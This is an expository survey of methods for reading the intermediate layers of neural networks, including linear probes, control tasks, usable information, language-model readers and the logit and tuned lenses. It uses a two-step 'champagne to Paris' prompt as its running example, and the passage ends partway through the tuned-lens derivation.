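# Stable and readable representations in the intermediate layers of neural networks

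## The layers of a network and the questions asked about them

A neural network is a chain of numerical operations that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output, such as a guess at the next word or a label for the picture. The operations are arranged in layers, and each layer computes new numbers from those the previous layer produced. These numbers are the layer's state, and anyone who runs the network can record them at every layer. The states between input and output are called intermediate states. Research on their contents predates today's systems. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), includes Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 work, which showed that a network can learn to spread one concept over many of its units.

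There are several meanings to the question of whether an intermediate state holds something readable before later layers transform it. Even for a single network, the answer can depend on which meaning is intended.

### States in a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a position in a row. At every position it keeps one vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from the current vectors and adds it:

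$$h_{l+1} = h_l + f_l(h_l)$$

Here $h_l$ is the state that enters layer $l$, and $f_l$ is everything the layer computes. Applying the rule repeatedly gives the state at any layer as the starting vector plus the sum of all updates from earlier layers. A layer can therefore cancel an earlier update only by adding its negative.

The update runs two parts in turn, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Only attention moves content from one position to another. An attention head computes a query, a key and a value from the vector at each position. It compares the query at position $t$ with the keys at other positions, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted sum of the values to the stream at $t$. In a model that predicts the next token, later positions get a weight of zero, so content moves only from left to right. The MLP applies the same nonlinear function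 to each position separately.

Recording each token's vector after every layer gives a grid with one column per token and one row per layer. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) presents a viewer built around this grid for Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model from Google with 34 layers and vectors of 2,560 numbers. For this model, a ten-token prompt produces 340 vectors, or about 870,000 numbers. Percentages are a convenient way to give depth because models differ in their number of layers. Layer 17 of 34, for example, is at 50 percent.

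Normalisation rescales the vector in the stream to a standard size before each component of a layer takes it as input. A component therefore responds mainly to the vector's direction and hardly to its length, and an early update has less effect if later updates make the vector longer. After the last layer, the model normalises the vector once more and multiplies it by the unembedding, a fixed matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, and the model converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

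The two ends of the stream are easy to interpret. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) note in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, that the first state encodes little more than the identity of the current token, while the last yields the prediction directly. The network's design does not determine what the numbers in between mean, and a single number usually does not stand for a single thing. Barez and colleagues describe individual units that respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore often look for content in directions, which are weighted combinations of all the numbers in a vector. The word "representation" can mean the whole vector at one layer and position, or the part of it that carries a given content.

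### States in image networks

Image networks also work in layers, but their states have different shapes. A convolutional network slides small filters over the picture, so a layer's state is a stack of maps, with one number per filter at every location. Each number depends on a few neighbouring pixels in early layers and on wider regions in later ones. Many of these networks shrink the maps along the way, so the states of two layers can differ in size and share no common set of directions. Older convolutional networks replace the state at each layer, whereas later residual networks add an update to it, as transformers do. Barez and colleagues recount that when Zeiler and Fergus visualised the filters of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, they found that early layers detected edges and deeper layers responded to increasingly complex patterns. A vision transformer cuts the image into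 patches and treats each patch as a token. It follows the same update rule as a language model, except that attention usually runs between all patches in both directions. Image classifiers of both kinds end in scores for a fixed set of labels, so they have no vocabulary of words for translating a middle state.

### The champagne prompt

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, collects invited responses to the Claude study. In his response, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, discusses the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". The correct completion is "Paris". A person would go from champagne to France and then from France to Paris, though neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word "France". If a model takes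 the same two steps, "France" should appear somewhere in its intermediate states.

Attention limits where the two steps can happen, because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. "Champagne" is therefore the first position with access to the whole question, including "capital city" and "country". The model must produce the answer one position later, at "is", so attention must carry information there from "champagne". It may carry "France", with the capital still to be found, or "Paris", if both steps are complete by then. It may also carry only the mention of champagne, leaving both steps to the later layers at "is".

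Experiments on similar prompts give the two-step picture some support. In *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025), a model given a puzzle about the city of Oshawa first formed a representation of the country, Canada, and then reached "Ottawa", its capital. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) places the transition between the two steps at layer 5 of the model it examined. The probability of the final answer rose in the layers above it.

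A model can also get the answer right without the middle step. Zahedi and colleagues asked Gemma-3-4B-it for the capital of the state or country that contains a given city. In 92 percent of the 25 questions about American cities that it answered correctly, the state became readable at the last token in an earlier layer than the capital ("Texas", then "Austin"). For cities elsewhere, the capital became readable at the same layer as the country, or earlier, in 77 percent of cases. A memorised link from city to capital would produce that pattern.

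Longer chains depart further from the expected order. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, found no reversal in two-step questions. With four-step questions in Llama 3 8B, however, the final answer became decodable at the last token around layer 4 on average, while the first intermediate entity became decodable at the token that names the subject only between layers 5 and 6. The champagne prompt is thus a favourable case for observing reasoning layer by layer.

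Nanda raises another possibility, that the state contains no separate "France". It might instead contain a general direction for Frenchness, which gives "Paris" when added to a direction for capital cities and "France" when added to a direction for countries. The model would then find the Frenchness and capital-city directions in parallel and add them. He considers this unlikely for Claude, because in the middle layers replacing the intermediate entity changed the output more than replacing the answer did. In his team's replication on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, however, replacing the answer worked better. Nanda suspects that the replication's questions were too easy and included pairs that, like France and Paris, really were related by simple addition.

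Someone who reads only the text sees a question about champagne and the answer "Paris", but not the computation between them. Missing that computation is harmless in a geography question but can matter elsewhere. In one test, Gurnee and colleagues found words such as "fake" and "injection" at the top of their readings of Claude Opus 4.5 while it processed fabricated search results, although the model ignored those results entirely in its reply. Nanda expects larger models to fit more reasoning into the computation behind a single token, so he wants methods for reading that computation to complement checks of the reasoning that models write down.

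### Four questions about "France"

Whether "France" can be decoded from a middle layer depends on the reader. The reader may be a probe, a small separate model that learns to predict a property from the state, or a lens, which turns the state into scores over the model's own vocabulary. Shalev Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, shows how much the choice matters even for simple content, a digit that appears in the question itself. The study looked for the digit at the last token of the prompt in four language models. A probe that could compare ten versions of a question, identical except for the digit, identified it 79 to 88 percent of the time on average in three of the models. An ordinary probe, which is given one prompt at a time, managed 12 to 27 percent, where guessing gives 10. The digit had left a trace in both cases, so "decodable" means decodable by a stated kind of reader.

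Later layers use the content of a state if changing that content changes the output in the way the content predicts. For example, replacing "France" with "Japan" should make the model answer "Tokyo". To test this, the experimenter alters the state partway through the network and lets the remaining layers run. Later layers may use the content for one output but not for another. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the states of a model that had just processed a Spanish passage, the model named French as the language of the passage, but when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish.

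The representation of "France" can be stable in three senses, which a simple linear reader makes precise. Let $w$ be a direction for "France", and let $w \cdot h$ measure how strongly a state $h$ contains it. Persistence means that "France" can be decoded at many successive layers, even if each layer needs its own direction. A shared code is a stricter requirement, since the same $w$ must work at many layers. Context consistency means that the same direction carries "France" across different inputs, such as the champagne prompt and a sentence about the Eiffel Tower.

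The update rule shows why one might hope for a shared code in a transformer. Multiplying both sides by $w$ gives

$$w \cdot h_{l+1} = w \cdot h_l + w \cdot f_l(h_l)$$

so the score changes only by what the layer writes along $w$. If it writes nothing there, the same reader gets the same score one layer up, apart from the effect of normalisation. But a layer is free to write in that direction. Imagine a network in which each layer's update rotates the whole state by a fixed angle. "France" persists from bottom to top, because a reader who knows the rotation can always recover it, yet a direction fitted at layer 5 fails at layer 15. Or imagine that "France" lies along $w$ in prompts that begin with "The" and along $-w$ in all others. Within any one prompt the code may stay the same through every layer, and it still lacks context consistency.

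Nanda gives a reason to expect context consistency for some contents. The names of many different players should activate "basketball", and many later computations may need it, so using a single direction per layer is efficient. He sees no such pressure toward a single direction when only one component writes a content and only one other reads it. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a unit of information that one can identify across different contexts. This is a weaker requirement than context consistency, because the same information could appear in different directions.

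One question is whether the level where "France" appears is privileged, meaning that it has a role the other levels lack. A level may be a layer, a band of layers or a set of directions, and calling one privileged is meaningful only if we state that role. Gurnee and colleagues claim that a small set of directions between roughly 38 and 92 percent of the network's depth is specially available for report and for flexible reasoning.

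### Networks in which the answers differ

Each of the following imagined networks completes the champagne prompt correctly, and together they separate every pair of the four questions.

The first example is a hypothetical network with a memorised shortcut. At the position of "champagne", its third layer writes "France" and "Paris" along different directions. Attention carries only "Paris" to the last position, and no later component responds to the direction for "France". A probe finds "France" at every layer from the third on, always in the same direction and in every prompt about French products, so the content is both decodable and stable. Yet replacing it with "Japan" leaves the output as "Paris", because later layers don't use it. Something similar occurs in real models. Zahedi and colleagues found "Texas" readable at two positions in Gemma-3-4B-it, the city's name and the last token,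 but the model worked out the capital from the copy at the city's name. In Qwen2.5-7B, Shalev Merin likewise found that the country was readable at the last token but had no effect there.

A network can also use information that a linear probe cannot decode. Suppose a network handles only two countries, and its third layer outputs two numbers whose signs agree for France and disagree for Japan. Each sign on its own varies from prompt to prompt, regardless of the country. A linear probe, which can only form a weighted sum of the numbers, does no better than chance. The fourth layer, however, multiplies them and outputs "Paris" when the product is positive.

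A representation can be decodable and used by the network without being stable. For example, a network's third layer might write "France" into its state, and the fourth might read it, add "Paris" and subtract "France". A probe between the two layers would decode "France", and an intervention there would change the answer, but "France" would be gone after the fourth layer.

The answers to the other three questions can be yes at every layer of a network even when no band of layers is privileged. Suppose the starting vector of the token "champagne" already contains "France", and each of thirty layers takes it from there and adds one thirtieth of the push towards "Paris" at the last position. "France" is then decodable at every layer, along one direction that also works in other prompts, and all thirty layers use it. Intervening at a lower layer changes the output more, because more layers are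 still to come, but the effect shrinks by the same small amount with each layer, so it doesn't separate one band of layers from the next.

Conversely, an older kind of network without a residual stream might have one very narrow layer that all information must pass through. That makes the layer privileged, but it represents "France" in a compressed code that changes with the wording of the prompt and that no probe tried so far can read.

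## Decodable information: what a probe finds in a layer

The usual test of whether a middle layer contains "France" is to train a linear probe on its states. An experimenter runs the network on many inputs with known labels, such as prompts about French, Japanese and Italian products, and records the state $h$ at one layer each time. A small classifier then learns to predict the label from the state:

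$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W h + b)$$

Here $W$ holds one row of weights per label and $b$ one constant per label. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities that sum to one. Training adjusts only $W$ and $b$, not the network, so that the correct labels get high probabilities. We measure the probe by its accuracy on inputs not used to train it, and repeating the procedure at every layer gives a curve of accuracy against depth. Each layer has its own $W$, so a curve that stays high is evidence that the information persists, but not that the layers encode it in the same way.

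Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method on image classifiers and compared the probes to thermometers placed throughout the network. In ResNet-50, a residual network that sorts photographs into categories, a probe on the raw image misclassified 99 percent of the test photographs. The error was 76 percent after the seventh residual block and 31 percent after the sixteenth and last. It rose only once along the way, by one percentage point. This steady decline surprised them, because training rewards only the last layer for making the categories linearly separable.

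A fall in probe error from layer to layer doesn't prove that the network has learned anything about the property being predicted. To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio averaged each map over the whole picture, so the probe on the raw image had three numbers, one per colour channel, and the probe at the last block had 2,048. Some of the improvement may come from the larger number of measurements. They also probed a small network for handwritten digits before any training, and the error fell from 8 percent to 2 percent across its layers even though the weights were still random. The picture probes also predicted the same categories the network was trained on, and the best layer for other visual tasks can be a different one.

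### The order of grammar and meaning in BERT

In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) applied probes to BERT, a transformer from Google that learns to fill in masked words. They used eight labelling tasks, from parts of speech to coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Each probe received only the vectors of the words it had to label, so any information it used about the rest of the sentence had to come from BERT.

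A probe at a single layer can miss content that is spread over several layers. Tenney and colleagues therefore trained a series of probes, in which probe $l$ could combine layer $l$ with all the layers below it. The gain from one additional layer is $\Delta_l = \mathrm{Score}_l - \mathrm{Score}_{l-1}$, and averaging the layer numbers with these gains as weights gives an "expected layer" for the task:

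$$\bar{l} = \frac{\sum_l l\,\Delta_l}{\sum_l \Delta_l}$$

If a probe scores 60 with the initial word vectors alone, 80 with layer 1 added and 90 with layer 2 added, the expected layer is $(1 \times 20 + 2 \times 10)/30$, or about 1.3.

In the 24-layer version of BERT, parts of speech became decodable first, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference. Older language software ran its stages in roughly the same order. Information about grammar was concentrated in a few layers, while information about meaning was spread over nearly all of them.

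Individual sentences often departed from this average order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes on the lower layers labelled "toronto" as a place. On higher layers, after probes could identify "toronto" as the thing being smoked, the label changed to an organisation, the sports team. A label that is clearly decodable at an intermediate layer can therefore change in later layers.

The average order also depends on the context lengths of the examples. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, reproduced the order in the 12-layer version of BERT but disputed that it reflects the type of task. Tasks also differ in context length, the distance between the words that a label depends on, and for several tasks longer distances raised the expected layer. Within every range of lengths, dependencies had a lower expected layer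 than the names of people and places. But the order reversed in a dataset of long dependencies (nine tokens or more) and short names (three to five). By varying the lengths, Slobodkin and colleagues could produce 196 of the 5,040 conceivable rankings of seven tasks. The order is therefore not arbitrary, but anyone claiming that one kind of processing precedes another needs to specify the examples used.

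*Layer-Order Inversion* found the reversed order in four-step questions but not in two-step ones, which supports the same conclusion. The layer at which a probe first succeeds depends on the task, the token and the examples, so it is a poor guide to when the network carries out each step of its reasoning.

### Why mere presence is trivial

Accuracy that rises with depth looks like information accumulating layer by layer. For the state of a whole layer, that cannot happen. Mutual information, written $I(T;h)$, measures in bits how much a state $h$ reduces the uncertainty about a property $T$. Let $X$ be the input and $h_l$ the vectors at all positions after layer $l$. The next layer computes its result from $h_l$ and has no other access to the input, so it can preserve or lose information about $T$ but has nowhere to get more:

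$$I(T; h_{l+1}) \le I(T; h_l) \le I(T; X)$$

By the data-processing inequality, the vectors a network computes from a sentence cannot contain more information about its grammar than the sentence itself does. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) went further, concluding that BERT's output contains exactly as much of this information as the sentence. Two different sentences will practically never produce exactly the same vectors, so in principle the sentence can be recovered from them.

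The claim "this layer contains information about the country" is therefore empty when it refers to the whole layer. The words of the champagne prompt already determine the country for a reader who knows enough about wine. Depth changes how easily a reader can extract the answer. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and the same file printed as rows of hexadecimal digits. The digits contain at least as much information as the picture, but a person can recognize the lion quickly only from the picture.

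The argument fails for a single token position, because attention brings in content from other positions. In the champagne prompt, the first state at "is" encodes little beyond the word itself and nothing about France, but the state there twenty layers later may encode a great deal about France. The inequality still holds for the row as a whole, since the row included "champagne" from the start.

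*The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019) estimated how much information the vector at a position carried about the token originally there. In a model trained to fill in masked words, the amount fell through most of the network and recovered in the top two layers. The recovered information must have come from other tokens in the sentence. So when a probe does better in later layers at the last token of a prompt, attention may have delivered content that was missing before, or the layers may have put content that was already there into a form the probe can read.

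### Information that a given reader can use

The phrase "ease of access" needs a definition, and Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply one. They fix a class of readers $\mathcal{V}$, such as all linear probes, and ask how well the best reader in the class can predict the property with and without the state. The measure of failure is the average of $-\log_2$ of the probability that the reader gave to the true label. This is 0 bits for a reader that is certain and right, and 1 bit for a reader that gives each of two labels a probability of one half. With the state, the best achievable value is

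$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid h) = \min_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f(T \mid h)\right]$$

and the usable information is the improvement over having no state at all:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid h)$$

In the imagined network with two countries, a pair of numbers has equal signs for France and opposite signs for Japan. Suppose each number is $+1$ or $-1$, with all four combinations equally likely. The pair determines the country, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But each number alone is as likely to be positive for France as for Japan, and no weighted sum of the two helps on average. The best linear probe therefore gives each country a probability of one half, so the usable information for linear probes is 0 bits. The next layer multiplies the two numbers. The product is $+1$ for France and $-1$ for Japan, so a linear probe can now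 use the whole bit.

Computation can thus create usable information, although it cannot create mutual information. Xu and colleagues compare this to decryption. An encrypted message contains its plaintext in the mathematical sense, but a reader without the key or unlimited computing power cannot recover it. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible reader, their measure reduces to ordinary mutual information. For linear readers that predict a number, it is proportional to $R^2$, the share of variance explained. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) adds a conditional version, which measures how much usable information a state adds to a variable the reader already has, such as the word at that position.

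This definition settles much of an older dispute about how powerful a probe should be. Many researchers prefer simple probes because a complex one might solve the task by itself. Pimentel and colleagues argue that one should always choose the best-performing probe, because any probe's performance gives only a lower bound on the mutual information and the best probe gives the tightest bound. This is correct if the goal is to estimate mutual information. But they also prove that mutual information is the same for BERT's output as for the raw sentence, and they call for a more formal definition of ease of extraction.

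Researchers still have to choose the class of probes. One reason to include linear probes is that attention heads compute their queries, keys and values as weighted sums of the normalised vector, and MLPs also start with weighted sums. If a linear probe can read a property, the next component could therefore pick it up in its first step. A linear probe's failure is weaker evidence that the next layer can't use the property, because that layer may combine its weighted sums in nonlinear ways, like the multiplication above. In Shalev Merin's digit experiment, the probe that compared several prompts did far better than the ordinary one, which also shows how much a richer class can recover.

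### From a successful probe to a representation

When a simple probe recovers a property from a layer, researchers often infer that the layer represents that property. This inference needs several further premises, any of which can be false.

One premise is that the layer adds information that wasn't already readable in the input. Parts of speech show how easily this can be false. Tenney and colleagues found that 89 percent of these labels were already correct at layer 0, before BERT had processed any context, because most words nearly always belong to the same part of speech. Pimentel and colleagues measured the contribution of context directly by comparing what a probe could extract from BERT's vectors with what it could extract from vectors that depended only on the word itself. For parts of speech, the probe extracted more from BERT's vectors in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical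 dependencies, it extracted more in all eleven, but by at most 12 percent. Any probing result should include this comparison, since 97 percent accuracy shows little about the layer's contribution if the word alone gives 96 percent.

The inference also assumes that the probe hasn't memorised the task. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this. For each word in the vocabulary, they drew one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and assigned it to every occurrence of that word. Because the tags are random, a probe has to identify the word from its vector and memorise its tag to get them right. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

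A linear probe on ELMo, a recurrent language model that predates BERT, labelled 97.2 percent of words correctly on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control task, which uses random labels. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 percent on the real task and 92.8 percent on the control task, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. With 10 hidden units instead, the probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 80.6 percent on the control task. When the task was to predict which word each word depends on, the 1,000-unit probe did slightly better on random labels than on real ones.

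Selectivity can change which layer looks best. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy on the real task than its second (97.2 versus 96.6 percent) but lower selectivity (26.0 versus 31.4 points). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read in the first layer, and that a probe can exploit this on both the real and the control task.

Suppose that a probe at layer 10 reaches 95 percent accuracy on a property and 90 percent on random labels, while a probe of the same design at layer 20 reaches 92 and 60 percent. Layer 10 has the higher accuracy on the property, but its probe could have achieved almost all of it by memorising a label for each word. Memorising takes the layer 20 probe to only 60 percent, so its 92 percent is better evidence that something about the property itself is readable. The layer 10 probe might still be relying on the property throughout,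 since the layer's state could hold both the property and the word in readable form. The 5-point difference therefore doesn't measure how much of the probe's accuracy comes from the property. Testing both probes on words absent from their training would help show whether they rely on memorised labels, which are useless for new words.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the logic of control tasks on similar grounds. Its method, which probes a language model by prompting it, reached 74.48 percent on random tags, only 19.80 points below its result on real ones. That small gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, though another test in the same study ranked it the most selective. The contradiction comes from assuming that only the probe can be responsible for success on random tags. A random tag depends on the word, which the state contains, so the layer also contributes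 to that success.

An alternative is to measure how many bits it takes to transmit the correct labels to someone who already has the states. This count includes the bits used to describe the probe or to train it, so a probe that has to memorise thousands of arbitrary pairs scores badly even if it is accurate. According to *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), this measure, unlike selectivity, does not require careful tuning of probe size.

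### Correlates and new kinds of input

Even a highly selective probe may be detecting the wrong property. Suppose every prompt about France in a dataset concerns food and every prompt about Japan concerns electronics. A probe trained to tell the countries apart could reach 98 percent accuracy by separating food from machines. A test with random labels wouldn't expose this, because the states do encode the difference between food and machines, and the probe can use it without memorising anything. Held-out prompts from the same dataset wouldn't expose it either, because country and topic are still matched in them. The experimenter would need prompts that pair the countries with other topics, such as one about sake and one about French trains.

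The problem is more serious for properties like truthfulness and deception, which are hard to label cleanly. An experimenter who collects deceptive states by instructing a model to lie may end up with a probe that detects the instruction rather than the deception. The probe would do well on other prompts that tell the model to lie, but it might fail completely on a model that misleads a user without being told to.

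In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's state at the first token of its answer and trained a classifier to predict whether the answer would be right. They used random forests, which combine many decision trees and can pick up nonlinear patterns, so the classifier may use information that a linear probe would miss. The questions came from two datasets, TriviaQA, which has open trivia questions, and MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions from many subjects. The table compares the classifier's accuracy at each model's best layer with the accuracy of always guessing the more common outcome, both in percent.

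| Model | TriviaQA, guess | TriviaQA, classifier | MMLU, guess | MMLU, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 69.9 | 75.9 | 60.4 | 74.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 59.1 | 67.9 | 53.8 | 68.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 62.1 | 70.2 | 54.8 | 67.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 73.5 | 78.5 | 71.7 | 80.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 56.7 | 78.2 | 69.2 | 77.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 56.5 | 74.9 | 62.7 | 74.6 |

Liu, Jain and colleagues summarize their classifiers' accuracy as about 75 percent. The gain over guessing is a fairer measure, and it ranges from 5 percentage points for Gemma 2 9B to more than 21 for Qwen 2.5 7B, both on TriviaQA. The models' stated confidence was usually a less accurate predictor than a classifier that read their internal states. Llama 3 8B was an exception on TriviaQA, where its stated confidence predicted whether its own answers were correct 78.9 percent of the time, three points better than the classifier.

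How early a classifier can detect correctness depends on the features it receives. The classifiers on hidden states improved with depth and did best on late layers. In the same study, classifiers given statistics about each layer's provisional predictions did about as well with early layers as with later ones, and combining the statistics from all the layers before the last worked better than using the last layer alone.

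Each classifier was trained and tested on the same dataset, so the accuracies don't show how well a classifier trained on one dataset would do on the other. The study also scored how far each layer's MLP shifts the provisional prediction. On TriviaQA, which has open trivia questions, this score separated right from wrong answers fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.77. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing.) On MMLU, which is multiple-choice, the AUROC fell to between 0.54 and 0.56, even though the classifier had been retrained on MMLU questions. A probe that relied on this score therefore could not have transferred well between the two datasets.

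More recent work adapts the controls to shortcuts in a particular dataset. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on states from the reasoning a model writes before its answer, to predict whether patching each state will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning than with late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can still use position, but it can't learn what distinguishes successful states from failed ones at that position. All 50 of the study's main probes beat this control, by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

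Saying that a layer "represents" a property usually also implies that later layers use it. Probe accuracy alone cannot establish this without an intervention, such as removing the property from the state.

### Language models as readers

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect, so probing won't find "France" in a layer unless someone trains a probe for it. Some newer methods use a language model to describe the layer's representations in ordinary words. Barez and colleagues distinguish methods that use the model as it is from methods that train it further for this task.

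Patchscopes belongs to the first kind. The experimenter takes a state from the run under study and inserts it into a second run with a different prompt, such as one that asks the model to repeat or describe a word. The inserted state replaces that word's own state, and the model continues the text. In the second kind, which includes LatentQA and activation oracles, researchers train a language model on many pairs of states and questions until it can answer new questions about a state. In a natural language autoencoder, one model describes the state in writing without being given a question, and another tries to reconstruct the state from the description alone.

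These readers belong to a very large class $\mathcal{V}$ and add knowledge of their own. Suppose an activation oracle receives the state at "champagne" and outputs "France" when prompted for the country involved. The state may contain "France" in a form that the original model could use. It may also contain only "champagne", and the oracle inferred "France" from it. Or it may contain nothing relevant, and "France" was simply a likely answer to a question about countries. The answer describes a step in the original model's reasoning only in the first case.

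Several checks can separate these cases. If the oracle gives the same answer when it receives a state from an unrelated prompt, or random numbers, the answer doesn't come from the state. If it does equally well with the prompt's text in place of the state, its answer may come entirely from what it learned in training. Comparing layers also helps. The first state at "champagne" identifies little more than the token, so an oracle that answers "France" from that state must be supplying the link. The same answer at layer 20 is then weak evidence that the original model has made the link. The cleanest tests use facts that the oracle couldn't guess, such as a random digit mentioned earlier in the prompt.

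The reconstruction step partly checks an autoencoder's description. A good reconstruction shows that the description as a whole preserves much of the state, but not that each sentence is true, since the second model may ignore a false sentence or treat certain phrases as a private code. An experimenter can test a particular claim by deleting it, or by changing "France" to "Japan", and measuring how much worse the reconstruction gets. To test for a private code, the experimenter can reword the description without changing its meaning. If the reconstruction then gets much worse, the information was in the choice of words rather than their meaning.

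## Reading a layer in the model's own vocabulary: the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses

Lenses apply the network's last step, normalisation followed by the unembedding $W_U$, to an intermediate state, which gives a ranked list of words for any layer and position. Unlike probes, they need no labelled examples, and they don't need a second language model.

Training shapes the unembedding for final states, however, and an intermediate state may hold the same content along different directions. The three main lenses differ in the matrix $A_l$ that they apply to the state first:

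$$\mathrm{lens}(h_l) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U \,\mathrm{norm}(A_l h_l))$$

In the logit lens, $A_l$ is the identity, which leaves the state unchanged. The tuned lens uses a trained matrix and adds a trained constant vector $b_l$. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses the average derivative of the final state with respect to the state at layer $l$. A lens reads "France" when it gives that token the highest score.

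A model with only two numbers in its stream shows why the matrix matters. Let the unembedding have the row $(1, 0)$ for "France" and $(0, 1)$ for "Paris", and leave out normalisation. Suppose the state at a middle layer is $(0, 2)$. The logit lens multiplies it by the two rows, gets 0 for "France" and 2 for "Paris", and reads "Paris". But suppose the later layers do nothing except swap the two coordinates, which they can do here by adding $(2, -2)$. The final state is then $(2, 0)$ and the model outputs "France". The matrix that corrects the reading is the swap itself:

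$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

With this matrix, the lens outputs "France". The tuned lens would learn this matrix, or another map that gives the same probabilities, because the matrix reproduces the model's output. The J-lens would also compute this matrix, because the derivative of a swap is the same swap at every state. The two corrected lenses give the same output as long as the later layers are linear.

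### The logit lens in GPT-2

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*, which examined GPT-2. The largest version of GPT-2 has 48 layers, vectors of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into its first vectors and to turn its last vectors into scores for the next token. Since the matrix relates both the first and last vectors to tokens, nostalgebraist asked whether it could also be used to interpret the vectors in between.

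Through the logit lens, the earliest layers often gave nonsense or words of the right part of speech, and later layers gave better guesses. After the words "GPT-3, an", for example, the intermediate guesses included "enormous" and "massive". The input token seemed to vanish after the first layer, where the lens's distribution was already closer to the final prediction than to the input. Readers suggested also measuring the input token's rank, which often stayed in the hundreds or thousands, well above most of the vocabulary, so the token had not vanished as completely as it first seemed.

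In one test, GPT-2 read a text that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma". It correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word became the logit lens's top prediction only in the very last layers. As with probes, this reading alone doesn't show whether attention brought the word in that late or the state already held it in a form the lens couldn't read.

As nostalgebraist points out, a model with exactly the same outputs as GPT-2 could rotate its state at every layer, which would make the logit lens's readings meaningless. The post gives two reasons why training might avoid this. First, the additive update rule makes it easy to leave directions as they are. Second, developers usually train transformers with weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. This favours many small changes over one large one, and small changes tend to preserve the directions in use. For example,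 if one layer makes a whole change with a weight of 1, the penalty is 1, but if ten layers each make a tenth of it with a weight of 0.1, the total penalty is 0.1.

Both reasons make a shared code more likely but don't guarantee it. Nanda suggests a third, which would explain how components that share a concept settle on one direction when almost any would work. Training on a single prompt may reinforce an arbitrary direction, but over many prompts the arbitrary choices would cancel out, while the direction that makes the model output the concept's name would keep recurring. He offers this as a hypothesis about why output directions work in middle layers, and notes that other arrangements are conceivable.

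### The tuned lens

The logit lens works much less well in some other models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that in the open models BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens gave no interpretable predictions for a sample text before layer 21.

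The logit lens also favoured some tokens over others regardless of the text. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probabilities over a large body of text and compared them with the final layer's averages using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they differ. The divergence was 4 to 5 bits at most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. For comparison, it was 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model.

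The update rule, applied from layer $l$ to the end, suggests where such errors come from:

$$h_L = h_l + \sum_{k=l}^{L-1} f_k(h_k)$$

The logit lens leaves out the sum. If the later updates have an average other than zero, every reading lacks the same constant vector, which the tuned lens restores with $b_l$. The directions that carry content may also change gradually with depth. Belrose and colleagues saw signs of this in how the numbers in the state vary together, a pattern that differed more between layers the further apart they were. The trained matrix $A_l$ corrects for this drift. For each layer, training chooses

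$$\min_{A_l,\, b_l} \; \mathbb{E}\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\mathrm{final}} \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{lens}}\big) \right]$$

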